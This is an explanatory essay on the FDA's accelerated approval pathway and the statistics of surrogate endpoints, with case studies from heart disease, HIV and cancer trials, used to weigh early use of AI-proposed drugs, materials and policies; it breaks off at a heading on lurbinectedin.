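# What accelerated drug approval teaches about loosening oversight of AI-generated discoveries

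## How accelerated approval works and why it is compared with AI-generated discoveries

Artificial intelligence systems now propose drugs, materials and public policies faster than anyone can test them, which raises the question of whether people should use some of them before testing is complete. Medicine has faced a version of this question since 1992, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on early evidence, but the company must usually run another trial to verify that the drug helps patients. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, counted 278 such approvals over those three decades.

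AI's pressure on oversight is easiest to see in drug development. Scientists at several of the largest drug companies, including GSK, Novartis and Eli Lilly, reported that AI had cut the time they need to make new molecules and bring them to the clinic by as much as half, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). Testing in patients has not sped up as much. Pearlman's *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026) compares it to a one-lane toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as any other car.

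An AI-generated discovery is a treatment, material or policy that an AI system proposed wholly or largely, and whose real-world effect nobody has yet established. The label is loose at the edges, since AI may have done one step of the work or all of it. The decisive check depends on the kind of proposal:

- A treatment might be a new molecule or a new use for an old drug. The check is a trial that measures what happens to patients.
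- A material might be an alloy or a battery compound whose composition a model has suggested. Someone has to make it, confirm that it is the compound the model described, and measure the property that made it interesting.
- A policy might be a tax schedule or a rule for choosing which restaurants to inspect. The check is a field test, in which some people or places get the policy, others do not, and researchers compare the results.

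The comparison is limited because accelerated approval comes with safeguards that many AI-generated discoveries lack. A regulator reviews the evidence first, the company has a legal duty to finish the testing, and the drug can be withdrawn. An AI-designed drug sold in the United States is subject to all three, because it goes through the FDA like any other drug. Many AI-generated materials and policies are subject to none. A manufacturer can often put a new compound into a product, and a city can change how it schedules inspections, without asking anyone whose job is to weigh the evidence. Often no law requires them to run the decisive check afterwards or to undo the change if the check goes badly. A good record for accelerated approval would therefore be weak support for using such proposals early, while a bad record would probably count for more, since it would have come about with the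 safeguards in place.

### The ordinary route

A drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people. The figures below come from the FDA, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Phase | Participants | Main question | Usual length | Share that moves on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
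| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and with what side effects? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

After phase 3, the company files an application and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each stage gives six or seven approvals for every hundred drugs that enter phase 1. Beasley (2026), in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, puts the approval rate at around 12%. The figures may differ because they count different sets of drugs, but by either figure, most drugs that look good enough to try in people never reach the market.

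Phase 3 is usually a randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, either a standard treatment or an inert placebo. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, in age, severity of illness and even traits nobody thought to record. If their outcomes then differ, the cause is either the drug or chance, and statistics can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

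Suppose a drug cuts the share of patients who die within a year from 10% to 7%. With 100 patients in each group, researchers would expect ten deaths without the drug and seven with it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time. With 1,500 in each group, they would expect 150 deaths and 105, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide less than one time in a hundred. This is why phase 3 trials are large. They are also slow when the deaths or heart attacks they count take years to occur.

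### What a trial measures

A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures. A clinical endpoint directly measures how patients feel, function or survive. In cancer, the clearest one is overall survival, the time from the start of the trial to death from any cause. A surrogate endpoint replaces a clinical endpoint because doctors can measure it sooner. For example, a scan can show tumour shrinkage within months, while a difference in survival may take years to appear.

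A surrogate is validated when a body of evidence shows that it reliably predicts a treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) give the example of LDL cholesterol, which the FDA accepts as a stand-in for the risk of heart attacks and similar events. They stress that a change the treatment causes in the surrogate must predict a change in the outcome, and that correlation between the two is not enough. Patients whose tumours shrink might live longer because they were healthier to begin with, in which case a drug that shrinks tumours would not necessarily lengthen anyone's life.

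US law distinguishes surrogate markers by how well established their link to clinical benefit is. Under the statutory definition, which appears in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, a marker "known to predict" clinical benefit can support regular approval, which doesn't carry accelerated approval's duty to verify the benefit later. A marker "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval. Accelerated approval is therefore designed to rely mostly on surrogates that nobody has yet validated.

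### Accelerated approval, step by step

Suppose a company has a drug that shrinks tumours in patients with an advanced cancer. It must first show that the drug is eligible for accelerated approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011) limits this route to drugs that treat such illnesses and offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. A drug that works in patients for whom existing treatments have failed would qualify.

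The company then needs adequate and well-controlled trials in which the drug improves the surrogate or an intermediate clinical endpoint, a direct benefit that appears before any effect on survival or irreversible harm. FDA officials judge, without a numerical threshold, whether the shrinkage is reasonably likely to predict longer or better life. The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, lets them draw on epidemiology, the biology of the disease, the results of other treatments and other evidence. They must also consider how severe and how rare the condition is, and whether patients have alternatives. The same surrogate could presumably be accepted for a fatal disease with no treatment but rejected for a milder one.

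If the officials are satisfied, the company gets full permission to market the drug for a specific disease and patient group, which regulators call an indication. One drug can have several indications, some with accelerated approval and some with regular approval.

By the date of approval, the FDA must also set the conditions for the confirmatory trial, the study meant to verify clinical benefit. These can include the protocol, enrolment targets and a completion date. Since a 2022 reform, the agency can also require the trial to be under way before approval. If it decides that no such trial is needed, it must publish its reasons.

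The process can then end in two ways. When the final report confirms the benefit and the FDA agrees, the agency changes the accelerated approval to a regular one, a step known as conversion. The alternative is withdrawal, the removal of the indication. As Beakes-Read and colleagues, who work at the drug company Amgen, describe it, the FDA may first ask the company to withdraw voluntarily, and can start proceedings if it refuses. The U.S. Code allows withdrawal on several grounds:

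- the confirmatory trial fails to verify the benefit
- the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence
- other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective in use
- the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material

The law calls the withdrawal procedure "expedited", but it still includes notice, a meeting, a written appeal, public comment and, in some cases, an advisory committee.

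An approval can also go years without reaching either ending. Beakes-Read and colleagues explain the informal names that FDA cancer staff use for such cases. An approval is "dangling" if its trial did not confirm benefit but the drug stayed on the market, and "delinquent" if it has missed its trial deadlines.

### Where the pathway came from

The AIDS epidemic led to accelerated approval. Strict trial standards delayed new treatments while people with HIV were dying, and those patients pressed for change. *The Need for the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2022), a factsheet from the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, credits the change to their willingness to accept a reasonable degree of uncertainty in return for earlier treatment.

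In 1987 the FDA issued rules that gave desperately ill patients more access to promising drugs still under investigation. Two years later, when AZT was the only antiviral AIDS drug on the market, patients began to receive another antiviral, ddI, before it was approved. "Our experience is still very limited," one doctor told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Widespread Use of Experimental AIDS Drug Approved*. The agency later approved ddI, and then a related drug, ddC, because they raised counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. After a committee reviewed ddI again, BioWorld quoted David Kessler, the head of the FDA, as saying, "We took a risk when we approved ddI." Kessler thought the agency had, on balance, been right.

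By then the FDA had already proposed a general rule, in April 1992. It published the final version in the Federal Register (1992) that December, and the rule took effect in January 1993. Three of the comments on the proposal had objected that no rule was necessary, and two of them cited ddI and ddC as evidence. The FDA answered that, for those two drugs, studies of clinical benefit were nearly complete, a federal institute was overseeing them, and the companies had agreed in advance to withdraw the drugs quickly if they failed. The agency wanted the same safeguards in cases where circumstances were less favorable.

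After the final results of a trial with 1,001 patients, FDA advisers soon decided that one of the two accelerated approvals, for ddC in combination with AZT, should be withdrawn, according to the Pink Sheet's *ROCHEs HIVID ddC IS EQUIVALENT TO ddI AS MONOTHERAPY*. A speaker named Barr told them that the standard had been "lowered with ddI" out of concern for access, and asked them to raise it again.

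Congress wrote the pathway into statute in July 2012. In the accompanying findings, printed with the U.S. Code, it called for faster access to new treatments for a broad range of serious conditions, well beyond the AIDS drugs that had prompted the original rule.

### Faster processing and weaker evidence

"Loosening" oversight can mean two changes with very different risks. One is to review the same evidence faster. For example, the U.S. Code lets the FDA start reading parts of some applications before the rest arrives. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported a more ambitious plan from senior FDA officials Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, under which companies would submit manufacturing plans and draft labels before a trial ends so that the agency could decide in weeks instead of a year. Rushing can cause mistakes, but the decision still rests on the same trial.

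The other change is to accept weaker evidence, which can save more time. Speeding up a one-year review saves at most a year, while a phase 3 trial can last four. Accelerated approval relies mainly on this second change, because it lets patients take a drug before anyone has measured whether it helps them.

The FDA has never accepted that description. One commenter on the 1992 proposal complained that the rule would let "belief rather than evidence" support a conclusion about a drug's effectiveness. The agency replied in the Federal Register that the legal standard was unchanged. Companies still needed well-controlled studies of an effect, though the effect was now on a surrogate, and the drug's label would make this clear. The evidence that a drug shrinks tumours can be as strong as in any other approval. But concluding that smaller tumours mean longer lives requires a judgement, which the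 agency itself called inevitable. The evidence is therefore weaker on what patients want to know, even if it meets the legal standard.

AI can also save time without looser oversight. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. With better drug candidates, fewer trials would fail, so the same amount of testing would produce more useful drugs even if each trial took as long as before.

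The harder cases arise when a model's forecast starts to replace the trial. Beasley reports that some simulated trials take a month or less. A simulated result is in effect a new kind of surrogate, quick to obtain but useful only so far as it predicts what happens to real patients. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi want regulators to validate such models against patient outcomes, not merely against other models. They accept that for a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparison may leave so little doubt that a further efficacy trial adds almost nothing. But they think a drug with a new and unproven target in Alzheimer's disease still needs a real trial.

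Volume was also a concern in 1992. Another comment in the Federal Register warned that the rule could put large numbers of ineffective drugs on the market because researchers could propose so many markers as surrogates. The FDA replied that the route was open only to drugs for serious illnesses that improved on existing therapy, and that a company would have to argue persuasively for its surrogate. The FDA assumed that officials could examine each case on its merits, at a time when every candidate drug had taken people years to find.

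## Statistical theory: when a surrogate predicts the outcome

Cancer patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer than those whose tumours do not, and a company that wants the FDA to accept tumour shrinkage as a surrogate can cite this fact. The ASCO Post's *Immunotherapy Trials for Metastatic NSCLC* reports an analysis of lung cancer trials by Bernardo Goulart and colleagues at the FDA. They pooled 13 randomised trials, with 9,285 patients, that compared chemotherapy with checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Patients whose tumours shrank died at 0.28 times the rate of the others, a figure called the hazard ratio.

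But this comparison is between patients, while the FDA has to compare drugs. It needs to know whether a drug that shrinks more tumours than its rival also keeps more patients alive. Even a randomised trial assigns only the drug at random, not who responds to it, so the patients who responded may simply have been healthier to begin with. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses this difficulty. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* calls a link between patients' own results patient-level surrogacy and a link between treatment effects trial-level surrogacy. Only trial-level surrogacy can justify replacing survival with tumour shrinkage.

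### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Under it, a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint.

To put this in symbols, let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the patient's history on the surrogate up to time t, and λ(t) the death rate at that time. Prentice's two criteria are:

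- λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S). Among patients with the same surrogate history, the death rate does not depend on the treatment.
- λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t). The death rate does depend on the surrogate history.

Prentice also excluded the unusual case in which a treatment changes the surrogate in ways whose effects on the death rate cancel out exactly.

The equality is the demanding part. Suppose 80% of patients whose tumours shrink survive for a year, against 40% of the rest, whichever treatment they had. The standard treatment shrinks tumours in 20% of patients and a new drug does so in 50%. One-year survival is then:

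- standard treatment: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%
- new drug: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

The treatment affects the sum only through the share of tumours that shrink. If that share were the same for both treatments, survival would be too. This is why a trial of tumour shrinkage can stand in for a trial of survival.

Prentice explained that for the equality to hold in a cancer trial, the treatments can't differ in their effect on survival by any route that bypasses the tumour, such as life-threatening toxicity. If the trial counts only complete disappearance of the tumour as a response, and partial shrinkage affects survival, the treatments also can't differ in how often they partially shrink tumours.

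The FDA's lung cancer data fail this test. Among patients whose tumours shrank, those who received a checkpoint inhibitor died at 0.54 times the rate of those who received only chemotherapy. Under Prentice's equality, that ratio would be 1. A regulator who looked only at response rates could therefore have undervalued the checkpoint inhibitors.

Choosing a better surrogate is hard because the requirements can conflict. For trials of breast cancer screening, Prentice considered using a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer in place of death from the disease. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it hardly ever died of breast cancer, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women within it faced the same risk of dying from it. Widening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

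Molenberghs (2002) noted that the criteria are not straightforward to verify, and that they match Prentice's definition only when the endpoints have two possible values. Checking the equality also requires a trial that measures survival, so the surrogate saves no time for the first drug. Even then, a trial that finds no remaining difference between treatments may have been too small to detect one. Prentice said he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept.

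### How surrogates fail

DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, trace surrogates' failures to the paths by which diseases and drugs act. A surrogate may be a by-product of the disease rather than a step on the path to the outcome, in which case a drug could remove it without helping anyone. Neurofilament, a biomarker that tracks severity and survival in the nerve disease ALS, may be such a by-product. The FDA accepts it as reasonably likely to predict benefit, but researchers still need to find out whether lowering it helps patients (McIntyre, 2024, *Surrogate endpoints*).

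Another possibility is that the disease causes harm in several ways and the surrogate captures only one. DeMets and colleagues expect this with checkpoint inhibitors, whose longer-term effects on the tumour may not appear in early scans. The surrogate can then miss a drug that works. *Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy* (Pagan, Sala and colleagues, 2025) includes a clear case, a trial that compared the checkpoint inhibitor nivolumab with the chemotherapy docetaxel in 582 lung cancer patients. The hazard ratio for progression-free survival was 0.90, with a confidence interval that included 1, meaning no effect. For overall survival it was 0.70, a substantial benefit. Weak surrogates should therefore concern people who favour early access as well as those who favour caution, because a weak surrogate can keep a good drug from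 patients.

Regulators worry most about harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. McIntyre cites BELLINI, a trial in which venetoclax improved progression-free survival in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but increased the risk of death. In chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, the same drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. McIntyre also cites PI3K inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs that had good surrogate results but turned out to cause serious toxicity and deaths. Outside cancer, the best-known case is a class of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate. Measuring overall survival reveals such harm because it counts deaths from every cause, including the treatment.

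### The surrogate paradox

Undetected harm can produce a result that looks impossible. Take the example above, but suppose the new drug is also toxic and lowers one-year survival by 15 percentage points, whether or not the tumour shrinks. With 1,000 patients on each treatment, the results would be:

| | Standard treatment | New drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tumour shrank | 160 of 200 survive (80%) | 325 of 500 survive (65%) |
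| Tumour did not shrink | 320 of 800 survive (40%) | 125 of 500 survive (25%) |
| All patients | 480 of 1,000 survive (48%) | 450 of 1,000 survive (45%) |

The new drug shrinks more than twice as many tumours, and on either treatment, patients whose tumours shrink do much better than the rest. But 30 more patients die on the new drug. A trial that recorded only tumour shrinkage would give the same result for this drug as for the harmless version.

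*Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox, and proved that it can occur even when a surrogate meets several of the formal criteria that statisticians had proposed. Later work looked for conditions that would rule it out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three that are enough together:

- patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes
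- the drug shifts the surrogate in the right direction across its whole range
- at any given value of the surrogate, patients on the drug do at least as well as patients without it

The toxic drug in the example meets the first two conditions but fails the third, since 65% is less than 80% and 25% is less than 40%. Researchers can check the second condition with surrogate data alone, but they need outcome data to check the first and third, and using a surrogate is meant to make outcome data unnecessary.

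In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) argue that such checks address the wrong question. Researchers run them on completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, where they already know whether the drug helped. They need to know whether the surrogate will predict the outcome in the next trial, which will measure only the surrogate.

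Their method estimates the chance of the paradox in that next trial. It uses several completed trials to estimate the curve that links the surrogate to the outcome in each treatment group, and how much those curves vary between trials. It then generates, say, 500 plausible sets of outcomes for the new trial and calculates the share in which the drug does harm. This is more realistic than assuming the old curve still holds, but it assumes that the new trial's curves have the same average and the same pattern of variation as those in the earlier trials. That assumption could fail for a drug that harms patients in a wholly new way.

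### Comparing effects across many trials

Researchers can also test a surrogate at the trial level. For each completed trial, they calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival, usually as hazard ratios on a logarithmic scale. They plot each trial as a point and fit a line through the points, giving larger trials more weight. R-squared is the share of the variation in survival effects that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where the line has no predictive value, to 1, where the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on survival perfectly. By a common convention, 0.7 or more is strong, 0.5 to 0.69 is moderate, and anything lower is weak.

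Several such analyses cover lung cancer immunotherapy, including one by the FDA, one by Pagan and colleagues, and *Correlation of ORR and PFS with OS outcomes in phase III trials* (Di Maio, Vitale and Bianco, 2026). *Surrogacy of intermediate endpoints for overall survival in randomized controlled trials* covers first-line treatment of advanced soft tissue sarcoma. The table gives each surrogate's R-squared against overall survival. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount.

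| Analysis | Trials | Response rate | Progression-free survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA, in The ASCO Post | 13 lung cancer trials, first-line | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Di Maio and colleagues | Phase 3 lung cancer trials | 0.55 in first-line trials; 0.79 for combinations with chemotherapy | 0.60 for combinations with chemotherapy; otherwise below 0.5 |
| Pagan and colleagues | 20 lung cancer trials | Not analysed | 0.49; 0.69 after adjusting for type of treatment |
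| *Surrogacy of intermediate endpoints for overall survival in randomized controlled trials* | Sarcoma trials, 1974 to 2017 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Most of these values are moderate and less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the FDA's 0.70 runs from 0.40 to 0.89, or from weak to strong. Goulart's team called its correlations generally moderate, while Pagan and colleagues called the team's result for progression-free survival strong.

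The link may be weaker still when early surrogate results are used to predict later survival. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) examined a later surrogate in breast cancer, the time until the disease progresses a second time or the patient dies. Across 15 trials, the R-squared between this surrogate and overall survival was 0.51. It fell to 0.31 when the surrogate as first reported was compared with survival after long follow-up. The second comparison is closer to a regulator's position, but only nine trials had the necessary data.

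Researchers have sometimes declared surrogates valid on weak evidence. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* found that 47 of the studies it reviewed, just over half, had endorsed this surrogate. Only 24 of the 47 reported a trial-level R-squared of at least 0.6, and 15 offered no quantitative argument. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, only one of the FDA's 15 validation studies for cancer drugs found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival.

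A surrogate with a low R-squared may still be useful. Each trial estimates its effects with error, which scatters the points even if the true relationship is tight. Treatments that patients receive after the trial drug stops working can also blur differences in survival. And even a mediocre surrogate can be informative if the drug's effect on it is large enough. Pagan and colleagues calculated the minimum size, known as the surrogate threshold effect. For men, a trial of average size would need a hazard ratio for progression-free survival of 0.68 or lower to predict a statistically significant survival benefit. A rule based on this threshold would let regulators act early on drugs with big effects and wait for survival data on the rest, which seems more sensible than accepting or rejecting a surrogate outright.

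### Where surrogates do well

Evidence supports the use of some surrogates. DeMets and colleagues cite blood pressure, which trials have validated for drugs that lower it. They also cite recurrence or death in colon cancer patients who receive chemotherapy based on 5-fluorouracil after surgery. McIntyre adds that progression-free survival correlates closely with overall survival in certain leukaemias, though it predicts overall survival poorly in solid tumours.

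Chronic myeloid leukaemia comes close to the ideal. An abnormal protein, BCR-ABL, drives the disease, and imatinib blocks that protein. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework*, explain that the level of BCR-ABL transcripts closely reflects how the drug works. Imatinib received accelerated approval on other surrogates, including blood counts and chromosome tests. Hsiao and Parast note that long-term studies later confirmed a survival benefit. Biologists understood unusually well how the drug affects the outcome, and most of the benefit seems to come through that mechanism.

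### Patient groups and new mechanisms

A surrogate that works on average may not work for everyone. Pagan and colleagues split their lung cancer trials by sex and found an adjusted R-squared of 0.77 for progression-free survival in men but 0.31 in women. They conclude that progression-free survival is a reliable surrogate in men but not in women.

That conclusion may be too firm. The trials included 7,528 men and only 3,008 women, so the estimates for women are noisier, which lowers R-squared, as the researchers acknowledge. Before adjustment for treatment type, the gap was much smaller, at 0.56 against 0.47. The result is a good reason to test surrogates separately in men and women, but probably not yet to apply different rules.

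Li and colleagues make the broader case with gefitinib, a lung cancer drug that received accelerated approval in 2003 because tumours shrank in about 10.6% of patients. Later trials found no survival benefit overall, but patients whose tumours had a mutation in the EGFR gene had far more responses and clearly longer survival on the drug. The example is weakened by the fact that response and survival both improved in these patients. Tumour shrinkage, the surrogate, may have tracked the benefit correctly, and the mistake may have been to treat all patients as one group. Li and colleagues distinguish a drug that works better in some patients from a surrogate that predicts better in some patients, and only the latter counts against the surrogate.

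If researchers know which patients a surrogate is reliable for, they can use it selectively. Knowlton and Parast (2025), in *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information*, propose a trial that relies on the surrogate for those patients and measures the true outcome in everyone else. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, assess a surrogate for use in a new population. No one can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so they consider a wide range of relationships between results with and without treatment that the data allow, and score the surrogate on the worst case. The score shrinks towards zero if the data can't rule out harm despite a good surrogate result. The method can therefore reject a surrogate that would have predicted well. It also assumes that patients with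 the same recorded traits would respond alike in both populations.

Validating a surrogate is even harder for a drug with a new mechanism, because there are no earlier trials of similar drugs to plot. DeMets and colleagues warn that validation applies to a particular drug or class and may not extend even to another drug in the same class. Progression-free survival had been used as a surrogate in chemotherapy trials for decades before checkpoint inhibitors arrived. Researchers had to test it again for these drugs because they act slowly and tumours sometimes seem to grow before they shrink.

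Prentice noted in 1989 that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but was unlikely to do so for drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice allowed that evidence for a surrogate could extend to closely related treatments. Some of the evidence from earlier drugs may therefore apply to an AI-designed molecule that acts on a familiar target in a familiar way, but little of it applies to one with a new target.

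## Randomised trials that tested surrogates against outcomes

Some randomised trials have measured both a surrogate and the outcome it was meant to predict. The best known, in heart disease, HIV and cancer, include both clear successes and unexpectedly bad results.

### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

By the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers were more likely to die. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports an almost fourfold increase in their risk of cardiac death. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats, and the FDA approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, though nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths.

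These were regular approvals. The FDA approved flecainide in 1985, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, seven years before accelerated approval existed. The case is therefore evidence against the surrogate, not against accelerated approval. It also shows a weakness of regular approval, which did not require the companies to run an outcome trial. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal body, investigated outcomes instead. Its pilot study had 500 patients, too few to detect an effect on deaths, as Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* explains.

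The full trial, CAST, recruited patients with mild symptoms or none. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 people and suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them. Only those patients entered the randomised comparison, so the surrogate had predicted success for everyone in it. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), or about 46 extra deaths for every 1,000 people treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. A second trial, of moricizine, was later stopped early too, after more deaths on the drug.

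CAST tested the drugs in patients whose arrhythmias were less dangerous than those for which the FDA had approved them. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the result to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

The FDA approved a later heart drug, flosequinan, because it could improve exercise tolerance in heart failure, but required a trial that measured deaths. Fleming and DeMets report that the trial found flosequinan raised the risk of death by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

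### HIV: CD4 counts and viral load

The Pink Sheet's *SURROGATE ENDPOINTS FOR AIDS DRUGS* reports that Fleming was already citing CAST as a warning when researchers began to debate surrogates for AIDS drugs. The CD4 count was the leading candidate.

The drug zidovudine (AZT) had reduced deaths among patients with AIDS, and doctors wanted to know whether people with HIV but no symptoms should start it too. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) reported a trial of 1,749 such people in Britain, Ireland and France. The trial randomly assigned 877 to take zidovudine immediately and 872 to take a placebo until they fell ill or their CD4 counts stayed low.

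After three months, the median CD4 count had risen by 20 cells per microlitre in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group. The gap lasted for up to three years, but estimated three-year survival was no better with immediate treatment (92%) than with deferred treatment (94%), and 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died. *Markers of HIV infection in the Concorde trial* (1998) suggests that toxicity was one reason. Markers of the disease were better with immediate treatment, but markers of toxicity, such as haemoglobin and white cell counts, were better with deferred treatment.

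CD4 counts predicted clinical benefit poorly in other trials too. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 16 major AIDS trials, half of which found that treatment delayed AIDS or death. CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of those eight trials, but also in six of the eight that found no such benefit. Of the 13 trials in which CD4 counts improved, only seven, or about half, found a clinical benefit. Treatment Action Group's *The Cycles of History* shows that AIDS activists had come to share this concern about surrogates, even though patients had campaigned for the faster access that surrogates made possible.

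In October 1996, Fleming and DeMets warned that viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, could mislead in the same way. New drugs called protease inhibitors reduced viral load substantially, but the effect might not last. The FDA had given one of them, indinavir, accelerated approval that March.

A trial already under way soon settled the matter in indinavir's favour. *A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir* (Hammer, Squires and colleagues, 1997) reports on 1,156 patients with low CD4 counts who had previously taken zidovudine. All received two older drugs, and half also received indinavir. The researchers measured viral load in a random sample of 190.

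| | Two drugs plus indinavir | Two drugs alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viral load below 500 copies per millilitre at 24 weeks | 60% | 9% |
| Average rise in CD4 count at 24 weeks | 91 | 18 |
| Developed AIDS or died | 33 of 577 (6%) | 63 of 579 (11%) |
| Died | 8 (1.4%) | 18 (3.1%) |

Both surrogates correctly predicted the benefit this time. A monitoring board stopped the trial in February 1997 because the benefit was clear. Accelerated approval had given patients access to indinavir nearly a year before this result, which could be decisive for people with advanced AIDS.

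### Imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia

The FDA gave imatinib accelerated approval for chronic myeloid leukaemia in May 2001, based on trials with no control group. One trial enrolled patients in the early, chronic phase of the disease who had not done well on interferon, the standard drug. Blood counts returned to normal in 95% of them, and in 60% the share of sampled bone marrow cells with the abnormal chromosome that marks the disease fell to 35% or less.

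The randomised trial, IRIS, assigned 1,106 newly diagnosed patients in equal numbers to imatinib or to interferon plus the chemotherapy drug cytarabine. After 18 months, tests found no cells with the abnormal chromosome in 76% of the imatinib group, compared with 15% of the interferon group. About 97% of the imatinib group had not progressed to the advanced phases of the disease, compared with 92% of the interferon group.

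After ten years, 83% of the imatinib group and 79% of the interferon group were alive, a modest difference. But about two thirds of the interferon group had switched to imatinib, typically within a year, so the trial largely compared early imatinib with slightly later imatinib. Results from before the drug existed give a better idea of its value. The Chronic Myeloid Leukemia Trialists' Collaborative Group had found that 57% of patients on interferon survived for five years, compared with 89% of the imatinib group in IRIS. Doctors may have diagnosed the later patients sooner or cared for them better, but those changes are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

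### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels. Its accelerated approval for breast cancer was based on E2100, a trial in which 722 patients with metastatic disease received the chemotherapy paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. Bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. FDA advisers voted five to four against approval, but the agency granted it in February 2008.

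Two more randomised trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, then paired bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. RIBBON-1 had two separate comparisons.

| Trial | Patients | Chemotherapy | Median progression-free survival, with and without bevacizumab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E2100 | 722 | Paclitaxel | 11.8 and 5.9 months |
| AVADO | 736 | Docetaxel | 10.1 (higher dose) and 8.2 months |
| RIBBON-1 | 615 | Capecitabine | 8.6 and 5.7 months |
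| RIBBON-1 | 622 | A taxane or an anthracycline | 9.2 and 8.0 months |

The later trials confirmed that bevacizumab delays progression, but by one to three months instead of six. None found a significant survival benefit. When researchers pooled all three trials, with 2,447 patients, median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 26.4 without it. The drug also caused high blood pressure and, less often, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the bowel.

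The FDA moved to withdraw the indication in December 2010. Genentech, the manufacturer, demanded a hearing, which was held over two days in June 2011. The company argued that paclitaxel was the right drug to combine with bevacizumab and offered to run another trial of the combination while the approval stood. Patients who believed bevacizumab was keeping them alive spoke in its defence. All six advisers sided against the company. The commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval, and the FDA's *Withdrawn* list dates the withdrawal to 18 November 2011. European regulators looked at much the same evidence and kept the combination with paclitaxel approved.

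Genentech ran its further trial anyway. In 481 patients, adding bevacizumab to paclitaxel extended median progression-free survival from 8.8 to 11.0 months. The effect was real but much smaller than the one that had led to the approval.

Much of the dispute was about whether delaying progression is a benefit in itself. If a growing tumour causes pain or forces a patient on to harsher treatment, a few months' delay has some value even if the patient lives no longer. Hamburg answered that the trials had not shown that patients felt better either, so there was no benefit to weigh against the side effects.

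### Lurbinectedin for small cell lung cancer

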